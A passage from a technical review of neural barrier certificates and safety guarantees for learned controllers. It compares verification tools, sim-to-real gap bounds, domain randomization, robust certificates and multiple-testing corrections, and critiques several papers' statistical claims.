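If the solver finds no violation, that result proves there is none, but a violation it reports may not be real. Z3, a common solver, determines exactly whether a violation exists for polynomial systems. For sines and exponentials, engineers use dReal, which works with a small numerical tolerance. Ren, Xue and colleagues (2025) point out in *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* that a violation reported by dReal may be an artefact of this tolerance. The loop is also not guaranteed to end, because each repair can create a new violation elsewhere.

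FOSSIL is a widely used tool that runs this loop. Kranzlmüller and colleagues compared it with their own method, which needs no separate solver because it penalises worst-case values over whole sets of states during training. In continuous time, a run can leave the barrier region only through its boundary, so their algorithm repeatedly splits the state space, discards pieces that cannot contain the boundary, and bounds the rate of change of h on the rest. The table gives mean times for both methods and for PRoTECT, a sum-of-squares tool, on three linear systems.

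| State variables | Set-based training | FOSSIL | PRoTECT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 s | 9.9 s | 0.8 s |
| 6 | 3.1 s | 12.2 s | 7.7 s |
| 8 | 1.0 s | 47.7 s | 67.8 s |

FOSSIL succeeded in 70% of attempts with six variables and 80% with eight, where it needed 17 rounds on average. Set-based training succeeded in all ten attempts on each of 13 benchmarks, including a nonlinear system with nine variables that took 1.1 seconds. It was slower than FOSSIL on four of the 13, in one case taking 19 seconds when FOSSIL took 0.1.

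The perfect success rate depends on choosing a suitable network. The simplest network always worked on the system with four variables, while deeper ones succeeded in 30% to 90% of attempts, depending on the settings. But the simplest network never worked on a benchmark with exponential terms, so a designer with a new system may have to try several networks.

### Equations from a single run

Wooding, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *k-Inductive Neural Barrier Certificates for Unknown Nonlinear Dynamics*, use the counterexample loop without knowing the equations in advance. They assume that the system has the form

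x⁺ = A·D(x),

where D(x) is a list of candidate terms, such as x₁, x₂² or sin x₁, and A contains unknown constant coefficients. The list may include irrelevant terms but must include every term that occurs in the real system. If it has N terms, then N suitable transitions without measurement noise determine A exactly, because they give as many equations as unknowns. A single run with five to seven recorded states was enough in each of the three examples.

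They also relax the one-step condition. A k-inductive certificate B, which is low in safe states, may rise for a few steps as long as it has come back down after k steps. For a constant c, it must satisfy:

1. B(x) ≤ 0 on the initial set;
2. B(x) > (k − 1)·c on the unsafe set;
3. B rises by at most c in one step, from any state with B(x) ≤ (k − 1)·c;
4. B is no higher after k steps than before, from any state with B(x) ≤ 0.

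B is at or below zero at the start of a run and at every kth step after that. In between, B can rise at most k − 1 times, by up to c each time, so it never reaches the level of the unsafe set. With k = 1, these are the conditions of an ordinary barrier certificate.

All three examples have two state variables. For a system with exponential and trigonometric terms, Wooding and colleagues trained a network with four hidden neurons on 1,000 points and set k = 2. dReal found a counterexample to the first candidate but none to the second. A polynomial system with k = 3 took seven rounds, and a pendulum needed a network with 32 hidden neurons. None of the three final functions satisfies the ordinary conditions, so the relaxation helped to validate these functions, but an ordinary certificate of a different shape may still exist.

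The proof depends heavily on the list of terms. Seven recorded states give six transitions, just enough to determine six coefficients per equation. The equations then fit the data perfectly even if the list lacks a term, so we can't detect the omission from the recorded run.

The proof also covers only the states the solver searched. Wooding and colleagues assume that runs stay in a square from −2 to 2 in both variables. In the polynomial example, however, a run from the permitted starting state (1, −1.5) moves to (0.55, −1.85) and then to (0.16, −2.53), which is outside the square. The certificate covers this run only until it leaves the square, although the theorem's safety guarantee is meant to hold for all time.

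### Exact verification of ReLU networks

Many neural barriers are built from ReLU neurons, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. For states that turn on the same neurons, the network is a single linear function, h(x) = w·x + b. The network therefore divides the state space into flat-sided pieces, with one linear function on each.

Ren and colleagues use this structure to check a barrier exactly for a closed-loop system ẋ = f(x). On each piece that the boundary h = 0 crosses, the rate of change of h is w·f(x), which must be at least zero at every boundary state. They proved that this condition is necessary and sufficient for the barrier region to be forward invariant, even though h has a kink and no gradient at the edges between pieces. If the condition fails anywhere, the region is therefore not forward invariant, whereas a failed check with most other methods means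 only that no proof was found.

The algorithm starts with one state on each side of the boundary and halves the distance between them until it finds a piece that the boundary crosses. It then moves through neighbouring pieces until it has followed the whole boundary. On each piece, it first uses numerical optimisation to look for a violation and then, for nonlinear systems, uses dReal to prove that none exists.

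An earlier exact method, from *Exact Verification of ReLU Neural Control Barrier Functions* (2023), also had to check every combination of pieces that meet. When ten pieces share a point, there are 1,023 combinations, whereas Ren and colleagues check at most the ten pieces themselves. They tested both methods on 24 trained barriers. Their method proved 17 valid and seven invalid, while the earlier one proved five valid and could not refute any. The table shows the most demanding cases for the new method.

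| State variables | Hidden neurons | Time | Barrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 96 + 96 | 13 minutes | invalid |
| 3 | 96 + 96 | 5.5 hours | valid |
| 4 | 24 + 24 | 6.3 hours | invalid |
| 6 | 20 | 5.5 hours | valid |
| 6 | 12 + 12 | 8.6 hours | invalid |

With six variables, checking a network of only 24 neurons takes most of a working day because the number of boundary pieces grows quickly. *SEEV* (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, 2024) reduces this number by penalizing boundary pieces during training.

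### Linear bound propagation

Linear bound propagation encloses the network between two linear functions, so it doesn't have to list the pieces. For example, if the input z of a ReLU neuron lies between −1 and 3, its output is at least 0 and at most 0.75·(z + 1). The algorithm encloses every neuron in this way and substitutes these bounds one after another from the output back to the input (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, *GEAR*, 2026). The result is a linear function of the state that lies below the network everywhere in a box. This function's minimum over the box is at a corner, so the computer can find it without further search.

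The bounds are valid but can be loose. At z = 0, for example, the neuron outputs 0, but the upper bound is 0.75. Splitting the range at zero makes the bounds exact on both halves. According to *Closing the Loop* (2026), leading verifiers therefore combine bound propagation with branch-and-bound, which splits the problem until every part passes or one yields a counterexample.

Checking a barrier requires more than bounds on h, because the barrier condition multiplies the gradient of h by the system's dynamics. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) extends linear bound propagation to the gradient and uses linear functions to bound the products from above and below. The method divides the state space into simplices and, if the result for a simplex is inconclusive, splits it along its longest edge.

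For networks with two hidden layers of 64 neurons, their method took 1.7 seconds on one benchmark, where dReal took more than ten minutes, and 5.8 seconds on another, where dReal took half an hour. It verified a network with layers of 128, 256 and 128 neurons in 145 seconds, while dReal ran out of time. The experiments ran on an ordinary graphics card with 6 gigabytes of memory.

The number of state variables is still a greater obstacle than the size of the network. A cart that balances a pole has four state variables, and verifying its barrier took 36 minutes and 3 million regions. Three other networks with the same two layers of 64 neurons needed between 1,432 and 25,446 regions. Graphics processors help because they can bound thousands of regions at once. Zhou and colleagues apply the same technique to general optimisation problems. They accept looser bounds on each region to gain this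 speed, and find the trade-off worthwhile in low and moderate dimensions.

In reinforcement learning, the verifier may also have to bound the policy's output. A barrier certificate applies to the system under a particular policy, F(x) = f(x, π(x)), so its proof needs bounds on both the barrier network and the policy network. A control barrier function only requires that a suitable action exists, so its proof needs bounds only on the barrier network, but the system then needs a safety filter to choose that action.

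### Is a deterministic proof stronger?

Within the model, a completed proof is stronger than any sampled bound. It guarantees a violation rate of zero for every horizon and every starting state in the region, however often the policy visits unusual states.

Sampling takes far less computation than checking every state in high dimensions. A test of 11,500 clean runs supports the same bound for two state variables as for 24, the number of joint angles and speeds in a four-legged robot with twelve joints. A grid of 11,500 points in eight dimensions has about three points per axis, which leaves some states almost half the width of the state space from the nearest point. The largest system in the recent deterministic studies above has nine variables and simple equations.

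A sampled guarantee can also cover a larger region than a proof can. Lin and Bansal enlarged their safe set by tolerating a few collisions, whereas a proof must exclude every unsafe starting state. Most verifiers also exclude some safe states because they add slack or use loose bounds. An operator who needs the robot to work in a narrow space may find the provable region too small to be useful.

A guarantee described as deterministic can also depend on a statistical estimate. Strong and colleagues assume a known Lipschitz constant and justify this by citing methods that estimate it from data. The simplest estimate is the largest observed ratio of the distance between two successor states to the distance between their starting states. This ratio cannot exceed the true constant, so the estimate is usually too low, and so is the slack. If the dynamics change sharply in only 0.01% of the state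 space, 10,000 random states have a 37% chance of missing that part, as in a direct test of the barrier. A guarantee that uses an estimated constant is no more certain than the estimate and should be reported with a confidence level.

The specification matters just as much. In the cart-and-pole benchmark of Vertovec and colleagues, the safe set requires only that the cart stay within 2 metres of the centre. The proof covers all safe states in the model, but it does not guarantee that the pole stays upright. Sampled guarantees have the same weakness, although someone watching the sampled runs may notice the pole falling.

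Finally, the proof applies only to the model. Samari and colleagues note that the mismatch between a model identified from data and the real system is difficult to quantify, and only certificates with a margin for changed dynamics allow for it. The cart's barrier h = d − v²/10 is provably correct at every state if the real brakes are as strong as the modeled ones. If they are weaker, the certified region contains states from which the cart hits the wall. More computation on the model could not expose this error, but one braking test on the real cart from the edge of the region would.

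## From the simulator to the real system

Every bound computed from samples depends on the next run coming from the same distribution as the test runs. Most test runs come from a simulator, so the bound limits violations there. *When Environments Shift* (2026), a paper on planning a path among other moving agents, warns that a safety guarantee for the training distribution may no longer hold when the distribution changes in deployment.

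An engineer needs a limit on the sim-to-real gap to carry a guarantee over to the physical system. Several methods turn this limit into a safety guarantee, but the limit is usually assumed, chosen by the user, or taken from a comparison between two simulators.

### How much a mismatch can add

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. "The run contains a violation" is one such event, so

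real violation rate ≤ simulated violation rate + TV,

where TV is the total variation distance between simulated and real runs. If a test has shown with confidence 1 − β that the simulated rate is at most ε, the real rate is at most ε + TV with the same confidence.

Small differences in single steps can add up over a run. Suppose that, from any state, the distributions of the simulated and the real next state are at most d apart. Start a simulated run and a real run in the same state. We can pair their random outcomes so that the two next states coincide with probability at least 1 − d. While the runs coincide, the same argument applies to the next step, so they are identical for all H steps with probability at least (1 − d)^H. One run can contain a violation that the other lacks only if they have separated. Therefore

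TV ≤ 1 − (1 − d)^H ≤ H·d.

The table shows what remains of a simulated bound of 0.1% when each run has 1,000 steps.

| Difference per step, d | H·d | 1 − (1 − d)^H | Bound on the real violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| 0.00001 | 1% | 1% | 1.1% |
| 0.0001 | 10% | 9.5% | 9.6% |
| 0.001 | 100% | 63.2% | 63.3% |

When d is one in a thousand per step, H·d reaches 100%, and even the sharper formula allows most real runs to contain a violation. Suppose that dust makes the real robot's wheels slip in one step out of 1,000, while the simulated wheels never slip. If every slip causes a collision, about 63% of real runs contain a collision. If slips are harmless, d is the same, but the real violation rate stays at or below 0.1%.

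This bound is useless for systems without noise. If the simulated cart brakes at 5 metres per second squared and the real one at 4.99, their next states never coincide, so d = 1. Noise makes the distributions overlap, but d remains sensitive to small differences. If both next states are normally distributed and their means differ by a tenth of a standard deviation, d is about 4%, and H·d reaches 100% after 25 steps. Adding up the steps can also exaggerate the gap. When the offset is the same in every state, the true distance between 25-step runs is only about 20%.

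### Calibrating for a bounded shift

An engineer who knows that the total variation distance is at most τ can guarantee a violation rate of ε in operation by certifying a stricter rate of ε − τ in the simulator. Robust conformal prediction applies this idea to calibrated error margins.

Hashemi, Lindemann and Deshmukh (2024), in *Statistical Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems under Distribution Shift*, use it to predict where a real system can go. They train a network to predict a run from its starting state, compute the set of states that the predicted runs can reach, and widen this set by an error margin. They set the margin by conformal calibration on m further simulated runs. To keep the share of larger errors at or below ε despite a shift of up to τ, the margin must cover this fraction of the calibration errors:

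(1 + 1/m)·(1 − ε + τ).

This fraction cannot exceed 1, so the method needs at least (1 − ε + τ)/(ε − τ) calibration runs. For a target of ε = 5%, that gives:

| Allowed shift τ | Minimum number of calibration runs |
|---|---|
| 0% | 19 |
| 1% | 24 |
| 4% | 99 |
| 4.9% | 999 |
| 5% or more | impossible |

These numbers support a guarantee only on average over calibration sets, and a guarantee with a stated confidence requires more runs. *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (2025) states that the shift must be smaller than the permitted error and that a larger shift requires more calibration data. A target of 0.1% therefore requires a shift below 0.1%, which few engineers could show for a robot.

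*Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) adds N/(N + 1)·(2·TV − TV²) to the permitted error, where N is the number of calibration states and TV is the total variation distance between the old and new state distributions. For a distance of 1% and a large N, that is 1.99 percentage points. A smaller correction is sometimes enough. Once the calibration data have fixed the margin, the shift can raise the probability that a new state exceeds it by at most TV, so adding one percentage point is enough in this example.

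None of these corrections supplies the value of τ. Hashemi and colleagues let the user specify it. In *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) assume a known limit on the shift between simulated and deployed runs, but acknowledge that this limit is often not known exactly in practice. They treat it as a setting that controls how cautious the result is. They also assume that every kind of run the real system produces has a nonzero probability in the simulator, which excludes effects that the simulator cannot reproduce at all. They test their method in a drone-swarm simulator.

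The theorem behind the correction requires only the distributions of prediction errors to be close between the simulator and the real system, not the distributions of whole runs. Each run has one error score, so the error distributions are easier to compare using real data. However, the guarantee depends on the largest errors, and a small real data set contains few of them.

### Training in many simulators

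Domain randomization does not require an estimate of the gap between the simulator and the real system. The engineer trains the policy in many simulated versions of the system, with masses, friction and motor strengths drawn at random from chosen ranges. A policy that copes with all of them is more likely to cope with the real system, and the method is now standard in robotics. But Han and Feng (2026) point out in *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* that it provides no explicit safety guarantee and leaves a risk when the real dynamics include effects missing from the simulators.

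One reason is that training usually limits safety violations only on average over all versions. Suppose that the simulated carts have brake strengths spread evenly between 4 and 6 metres per second squared, and that the policy starts full braking 12 metres from the wall, at a speed of 10 metres per second. A cart then needs a brake strength of at least 4.17 to stop in time, so about 8% of the simulated carts crash. A real cart has one fixed brake strength, and if that is 4.1, the cart crashes on every run.

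The correction for a changed starting distribution also applies to a fleet of carts with varied brakes. If no brake strength is more than D times as common in the fleet as in the simulators, the fleet's violation rate is at most D times the simulated rate. No finite D works for a single cart with fixed brakes, because the simulators draw brake strength from a continuous range, where any single value has probability zero.

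As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, construct an example in which domain randomization breaks a cost limit although every simulator is almost exact. An agent chooses between two actions, and each leads either to a state with both reward and cost or to a harmless state with neither. With a gap of one percentage point, the probabilities of reaching the costly state are:

| | Action 1 | Action 2 |
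|---|---|---|
| All simulators | 51% | 50% |
| Real system | 52% | 51% |

The cost limit corresponds to a 51% chance of the costly state. Training selects action 1, which earns more reward and meets the limit in every simulator but exceeds it in the real system. The example works for any gap of up to 25 percentage points between the simulators and the real system. When the gap is small, the excess is equally small, so the example does not show that a nearly perfect simulator can leave a large risk undetected.

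Wider parameter ranges don't always help. As and colleagues trained a policy for a simulated race car on a simple model of its motion, then tested it on a model that included tyre forces and detailed motor dynamics. Widening the range of the throttle parameter in training from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9 did not add the missing tyre forces, and the policy still broke the cost limit.

### Penalising disagreement between simulators

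SPiDR, short for "Sim-to-real via Pessimistic Domain Randomization", adds a penalty to the cost wherever the simulators disagree about the next state. It is based on the inequality

real cost ≤ average simulated cost + (γL/(1 − γ))·(average of W).

Both costs are expected totals over a run, γ is the discount factor, and L limits how fast the expected future cost can change from state to state. W is the Wasserstein distance between the distributions of the simulated and real next states. It is the smallest average distance that the simulated outcomes must move to match the real ones. Unlike total variation, W stays small when the simulated and real brakes differ only slightly. The factor multiplying W can be large, for example 99·L when γ = 0.99.

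As and colleagues prove that a policy meets the cost limit on the real system if training increases the cost of each step by this factor times the largest W over all simulators. Computing W requires data from the real system, so the algorithm uses an estimate instead. At each step, it predicts the next state with n simulators that have different parameters and adds up the variances of their predictions. It multiplies this sum, v, by a constant λ and adds the result to the cost. The policy then learns to avoid states where the simulators' predictions differ.

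Disagreement between simulators is not the same as distance from reality. A second theorem relates the two:

W ≤ C₁·v + C₂·κ + terms that shrink as n grows.

The constant κ, which As and colleagues assume rather than measure, limits how far the real dynamics may be from the average of the simulators. If all the simulators ignore tyre slip, they agree even where the real car would slide. Then v is small, κ is large, and adding more such simulators does not help.

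In their experiments, As and colleagues use real data to tune λ. They choose a range of values for which the penalty is about as large as the cost, start with the largest value on the real robot, and lower it until the measured cost is close to the limit. They argue that the first deployment is already safe if the initial λ is large enough, which an engineer must judge from knowledge of the simulator.

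SPiDR was tested on a remote-controlled race car, with five trials per policy, and on a four-legged Unitree Go1 robot, with ten. On the Go1, a step incurs a cost of 1 if any joint enters the outermost quarter of its range, where the legs may collide. SPiDR met the cost limit on both machines. Ordinary domain randomization met it in simulation but clearly exceeded it on the hardware. Simply lowering the cost limit during training also failed on the race car, even with a limit of zero.

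These results come from physical robots, which is unusual in this field, but there are few of them. The Go1 completed all its trials without falling, but ten trials of one policy without a fall show only, at 99% confidence, that it falls in at most 37% of runs. The theorem does not tighten this bound, because it limits the expected cost rather than the share of runs with a violation. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between formal guarantees, statistical support and empirical evidence when judging safety claims about robots. By that standard, SPiDR has a formal guarantee for a penalty it cannot compute and empirical evidence for the penalty it uses.

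### Certificates with room for error

A barrier can allow for the gap between the simulator and the real system if it holds for every system within some distance of the model. For the cart, h = d − v²/8 is valid for any brakes that slow it by at least 4 metres per second squared, where d is again the distance to the wall.

Wang, Wu and Singh (2026), in *Formal Synthesis of Certifiably Robust Neural Lyapunov-Barrier Certificates*, do this for neural certificates of reinforcement learning policies. Their function V proves both that a run avoids the forbidden states and that it reaches a goal. With the thresholds from their experiments, V must satisfy:

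1. V(x) ≤ 1 for every initial state x;
2. V(x) ≥ 1.2 for every forbidden state x;
3. from every state outside the goal with V(x) ≤ 1, V falls by at least a fixed amount m, at every state within δ of the predicted next state.

An ordinary certificate requires V to fall only at the predicted next state. Under the stronger condition, V falls at every step as long as the real system lands within δ of the prediction. The run therefore never reaches a forbidden state, and because V has a lower limit, the run must eventually reach the goal. The guarantee involves no probability and covers runs of any length.

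If V changes by at most L per unit of distance, an error of δ can raise it by at most L·δ. An ordinary certificate in which V falls by m therefore tolerates every δ below m/L. Wang and colleagues use this in training by limiting L and searching for the smallest limit that still allows a valid certificate. They also tried adding a margin of L·δ to the training condition and, separately, training on the worst nearby states that an optimiser finds. After training, a solver determines the largest δ that it can prove each certificate tolerates.

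The table shows this radius for an inverted pendulum with two state variables and a spacecraft docking task with four. It also shows the share of 10,000 simulated runs that succeeded under larger errors, which an optimiser chose at each step to do the most harm.

| Training method | Pendulum: proven δ | Pendulum: success at 0.01 | Docking: proven δ | Docking: success at 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
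| Ordinary | 0.0015 | 39% | 0.0094 | 34% |
| Limit on L | 0.0084 | 70% | 0.0172 | 83% |
| Added margin L·δ | 0.0033 | 69% | 0.0156 | 86% |
| Worst nearby states | 0.0078 | 89% | 0.0131 | 17% |

Limiting L gives the largest proven radius in both tasks, and on the pendulum this radius is 5.6 times that of ordinary training. The solver matters because the formula m/L alone would guarantee a radius of only about 0.0012 for the pendulum and 0.005 for docking.

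The pendulum results also show that safety can drop sharply beyond the proven radius. With a limit on L, every run succeeded at an error of 0.008, but only 70% did at 0.01. Random errors were far less harmful, and all methods succeeded in every run at up to 0.05. A worst-case radius is therefore cautious for random errors but not for errors that always push the same way, such as those caused by weak brakes.

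Wang and colleagues search for the largest δ that a certificate can tolerate. They test only in simulation and do not measure δ for a real pendulum or spacecraft. The certificate covers a wrong mass or motor strength as long as its effect on every state variable stays within δ in each step. It does not cover sensor errors, because the policy then chooses its action for a state that the system is not in. Wang and colleagues leave these errors to future work.

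### Measuring the gap between two models

A simulation-gap function replaces the single radius δ with a limit that depends on the state and the action. Let f be a simple model and f̂ a more detailed simulator. The function γ (no longer the discount factor) must satisfy

|f̂(x, u) − f(x, u)| ≤ γ(x, u)

for every state variable, every state x and every action u. A designer can then build a controller for the simple model that tolerates any error up to γ.

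In *Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function*, Sangeerth and Jagtap (2025) compare the two models at a dense set of states and actions. They train a neural network whose output lies above all the observed differences, then add a margin to cover the points in between. The margin depends on Lipschitz constants, as it does in a grid check of a barrier, and they estimate some of these constants from data.

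The allowance can be larger than the gap. In one example, a wheeled robot moves in any direction at up to 1 metre per second, with time steps of 0.3 seconds. The trained network's estimate of the gap along one axis is at most 0.11 metres. The formula adds an allowance of about 0.2 metres, although the robot moves at most 0.3 metres along that axis in a step. The "real" robot in this comparison is a model in Gazebo, a physics simulator for robots.

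This method assumes that the detailed simulator always produces the same next state from the same state and action. In *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026) used an earlier deterministic gap function to design a controller for a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot. They tested it in Gazebo, where noisy sensors and motors break that assumption. The robot hit an obstacle in 44 of 1,000 runs from the same starting position.

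For each sampled pair of a state and an action, their new method simulates one step 1,000 times and averages the resulting next states. It then fits γ above the differences between these averages and the model's predictions, plus a margin for error in the averages. With the new controller, none of 1,000 runs from the same position hit an obstacle. Sangeerth and colleagues report a guarantee of 95.95% for this task and 93.8% for a pendulum in PyBullet, another physics simulator.

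Sangeerth and colleagues state that the 95.95% figure covers the expected trajectory, which is the average over all runs, so it does not mean that 95.95% of runs are safe. The average can be safe even when individual runs are not. If half the runs in a corridor hit the left wall and half hit the right, the average path goes down the middle. The claim about the average also needs more proof, because in a nonlinear system the average of the next states generally differs from the state that follows the average state. Limiting the average error in one step therefore does not directly limit the error of the average path.

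The statistical argument has a gap too. It uses Chebyshev's inequality, by which an average of K independent draws misses the true average by more than a margin s with probability at most

variance/(K·s²).

For the robot's position, the paper gives a variance of at most 0.007, a margin of 0.01 and 1,000 draws. With these values, the inequality allows up to a 7% chance of error, but the paper reports 0.28%, which would match a margin of 0.05. Recalculating with the paper's formulas and its stated variances and margins lowers the overall guarantee from 95.95% to about 57%.

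A larger problem is that this probability applies to a single state-action pair, but the lemma concludes that all sampled constraints hold together with the same probability. Its proof takes the bound for the worst pair. If each average has up to a 0.28% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one of many averages is wrong can be much higher. The usual correction, the union bound, adds up the error probabilities for all pairs.

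The states cover an area of 4 by 4 metres and all headings, and every state must lie within 0.017 of a sample. Covering that volume takes at least 4.9 million samples. With 441 actions, there are more than 2 billion state-action pairs, and the sum of the probabilities is far above 1. Chebyshev's inequality therefore doesn't support the joint claim. The stated sampling plan is also hard to reconcile with the reported 8.7 hours of data collection, since it would require about 70 million simulated steps per second.

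The joint claim could still be true. Sangeerth and colleagues suggest that their variance limit is about ten times the estimate. If the noise is normal with a tenth of the stated variance, a miss of 0.01 is 12 standard errors, which would practically never occur even among 2 billion pairs. Chebyshev's inequality cannot show this because it also allows for distributions with much heavier tails. If the designer can assume tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with the stated variance, about 4,000 draws per pair would reduce the joint probability of error to 0.28%. With Chebyshev's inequality, the same result would take more than 50 trillion. Sangeerth and colleagues plan to explore an assumption of this kind.

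Either correction covers only the sampled pairs. Extending it to the infinitely many states between them requires a reliable limit on how fast the simulator's average next state can change, and Sangeerth and colleagues estimate that limit from data.

The printed gap function permits a position error of about 0.112 metres along each axis in a step of 0.01 seconds, but the robot itself moves at most 0.01 metres in that time. Errors of this size could push the robot across the whole area in about 40 steps, whatever the controller did. No controller can complete the task against every such error, so the printed function cannot explain the 1,000 clean runs.

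The runs themselves support the narrower claim, at 99% confidence, that at most 0.46% of Gazebo runs from that starting position hit an obstacle. This bound comes from a direct count, so it needs no gap function, and it applies to single runs rather than their average. But neither the count nor the gap function involves a physical TurtleBot. Sangeerth and colleagues assume that the simulator closely approximates reality and leave measurements on real systems to future work.

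### How many real runs are needed

Real data could replace these assumptions, but without further knowledge, validating the simulator takes as many real runs as testing the robot directly. Suppose the real system behaves exactly like the simulator except in a fraction τ of runs. The chance that none of n real runs deviates is (1 − τ)^n, the same formula as in the simplest test. To show with 99% confidence that the total variation distance is at most 0.1%, an engineer needs at least 4,600 real runs. The same number of real runs without a violation would directly show, with the same confidence, that the violation rate is at most 0.1%.

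A simulator reduces the number of real runs needed only if the engineer can put limits on how the real system may differ from it. Physics often provides such limits. If the strength of the cart's brakes is the only unknown and does not change, one accurate braking test can measure it. A barrier with a suitable margin then covers every run, including those from starts and at speeds untested on the real cart.

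The restriction can fail after the test. Brakes wear out, and wet floors lengthen the stopping distance. *Neural Barriers* (Pan, Catellani and colleagues, 2026) lists payloads and wind as examples of such changes for aerial vehicles, and its controller adapts to them during flight. Another option is to collect the test data where the system operates, as Dejavu does by testing candidate policies on production data.

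## Guarantees for a policy that keeps changing

A test covers only the policy that produced its runs. Reinforcement learning then changes that policy, and even a small change can matter over a long run. If an update changes the probability of any set of actions by at most d in every state, the violation rate over runs of H steps rises by at most 1 − (1 − d)^H. The same bound applies when a simulator differs from the real system by d per step. For d = 0.1% and H = 1,000, the bound is 63 percentage points. A useful guarantee therefore requires either keeping a valid barrier throughout training or testing each new policy before deploying it.

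### CRABS: training the barrier along with the policy

Many safe reinforcement learning algorithms learn what is dangerous from the costs of unsafe runs, so they cannot avoid violations during training. Luo and Ma, in *Learning Barrier Certificates* (2021), tried to avoid them entirely. Their algorithm, CRABS, starts with a policy that is safe but earns little reward, and with a list of forbidden states. It does not know the dynamics, which it assumes to be deterministic. It repeats four steps:

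1. Collect runs near the current policy, using the barrier to reject dangerous actions.
2. Fit a model of the dynamics to all data so far.
3. Train a barrier certificate h for the current policy under this model.
4. Improve the policy's reward while keeping it certified by h.

For each state and action, the model predicts a set of possible next states. Luo and Ma call the model calibrated if this set always contains the true next state. The one-step condition requires h to be at least zero at every predicted next state, so if the model is calibrated, h is also at least zero at the true next state.

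Luo and Ma build the other two barrier conditions into the formula for h:

h(x) = 1 − ln(1 + e^(f(x) − f(x₀))) − b(x).

Here f is a neural network, x₀ is the starting state, and b is a hand-written function that is close to 0 in typical safe states and above 1 in forbidden ones. At x₀, h is about 1 − ln 2 ≈ 0.31, so the barrier region contains x₀. The logarithm is never negative, so h is below zero in every forbidden state, whatever the network's weights. Training therefore only has to enforce the one-step condition. The algorithm searches the barrier region for states whose worst predicted successor has the lowest h, then trains the network on those states.

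During exploration, CRABS samples several actions from a noisy version of the policy and takes one that keeps all predicted next states inside the region. If it finds none, it uses the certified policy. As data accumulate, the prediction sets shrink and the algorithm can certify more states. A penalty on losing previously certified states also encourages the region to grow.

Luo and Ma tested CRABS on four simulated tasks, three of which reward the policy for operating near the safety limit.

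| Task | State variables | What earns reward | Safety limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upright | 2 | keeping a pole upright | pole within 86° of vertical |
| Tilt | 2 | holding the pole at about 24° | pole within 86° |
| Move | 4 | moving a cart away from the centre | pole within 11°, cart on its track |
| Swing | 4 | swinging the pole widely | pole within 86°, cart on its track |

CRABS had no violations in any of its four training sessions per task. The other methods had at least 80 unsafe runs even on the simple pendulum, and several hundred on some tasks. One of them, the standard algorithm SAC, earned the most reward in Move and Swing. A variant of CRABS with a hand-written barrier instead of a learned one had many violations and earned little reward.

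However, the theorem does not explain the zero violations, because the model in the experiments was not calibrated. Luo and Ma trained several neural networks and used each network's average prediction as a possible next state. The true next state almost never equals one of these few points. The barrier still works if h is no lower at the true next state than at the worst prediction, but nothing guarantees this. The search for bad states can also miss some. Luo and Ma say that how to obtain a calibrated model is an open question, especially when the data distribution changes, as it does whenever the policy explores new states. Four training sessions without a violation show only, at 99% confidence, that at most 68% of such sessions would contain one.

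*CBF-RL* (2025) addresses part of this problem by applying a barrier filter during training and changing the reward to favour safe actions. A policy trained with only the filter performed well with the filter on but much worse without it. The policy trained with both the filter and the changed reward coped best with disturbances to the dynamics. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) still lists scalable ways to find certificates, robustness to distribution shift and real-world validation among the gaps between theory and deployment.

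### Testing until something passes

Testing every new policy avoids the need for a calibrated model, but each test is another chance of error. Suppose that training produces twenty unsafe candidates and each has a 5% chance of passing its test by luck. If the tests are independent, the probability that at least one passes is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

The table gives this probability for other numbers of unsafe candidates and other values of β.

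| Unsafe candidates tested | β = 5% | β = 0.1% | β = 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| 20 | 64% | 2% | 0.02% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 9.5% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 63% | 1% |

An engineer who retrains until a test passes can run into this problem without noticing. If the training method produces only unsafe policies and each passes with probability 5%, one will eventually pass, after 20 attempts on average. The engineer will then report 95% confidence, although the procedure as a whole was certain to approve an unsafe policy.

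The simplest correction divides β by the number of planned tests. For twenty tests at β = 5% in total, each must use 0.25%. This only doubles the number of runs without a violation that each test needs to certify a violation rate of 0.1%, from about 3,000 to 6,000. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) divides the error probability among its candidates in the same way. *CSPI-MT* (Kallus, 2024) also tests several candidates against a baseline while keeping the overall error rate at the chosen level.

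This correction can work even if all tests use the same data. Suppose that an engineer trains each candidate without the test data, learns only whether it passed, and stops at the first pass. The test results then affect only how many candidates the engineer trains, so the list of possible candidates is fixed before the engineer draws the test data. With m candidates, the probability of a false pass is at most m·β.

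Reusing calibration states requires more samples when the feedback from them is more detailed. CP-NCBF, for example, retrains its barrier with the error margin from the last calibration. If it reuses the same calibration states, the new network depends on them through this margin. Suppose the engineer rounds the margin to one of ten positive values and allows five rounds. The first round has one possible network, the second ten, the third 100, and the total is 11,111. Dividing β = 0.00001 by this number raises the required sample size by 81%, compared with 14% for five rounds on fresh data. Without rounding, the number of possible networks is unlimited, so this correction cannot be used.

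Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022), in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, describe earlier methods that combine such rounding with a correction for the number of modifications. They study updates to released machine learning models, where collecting a new test set for each update may be impractical. Successive versions of a model usually make similar errors, so their test results are correlated. By accounting for this correlation, Feng and colleagues approve substantially more beneficial updates at the same error rate.

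### Retraining between a strict and a lenient barrier

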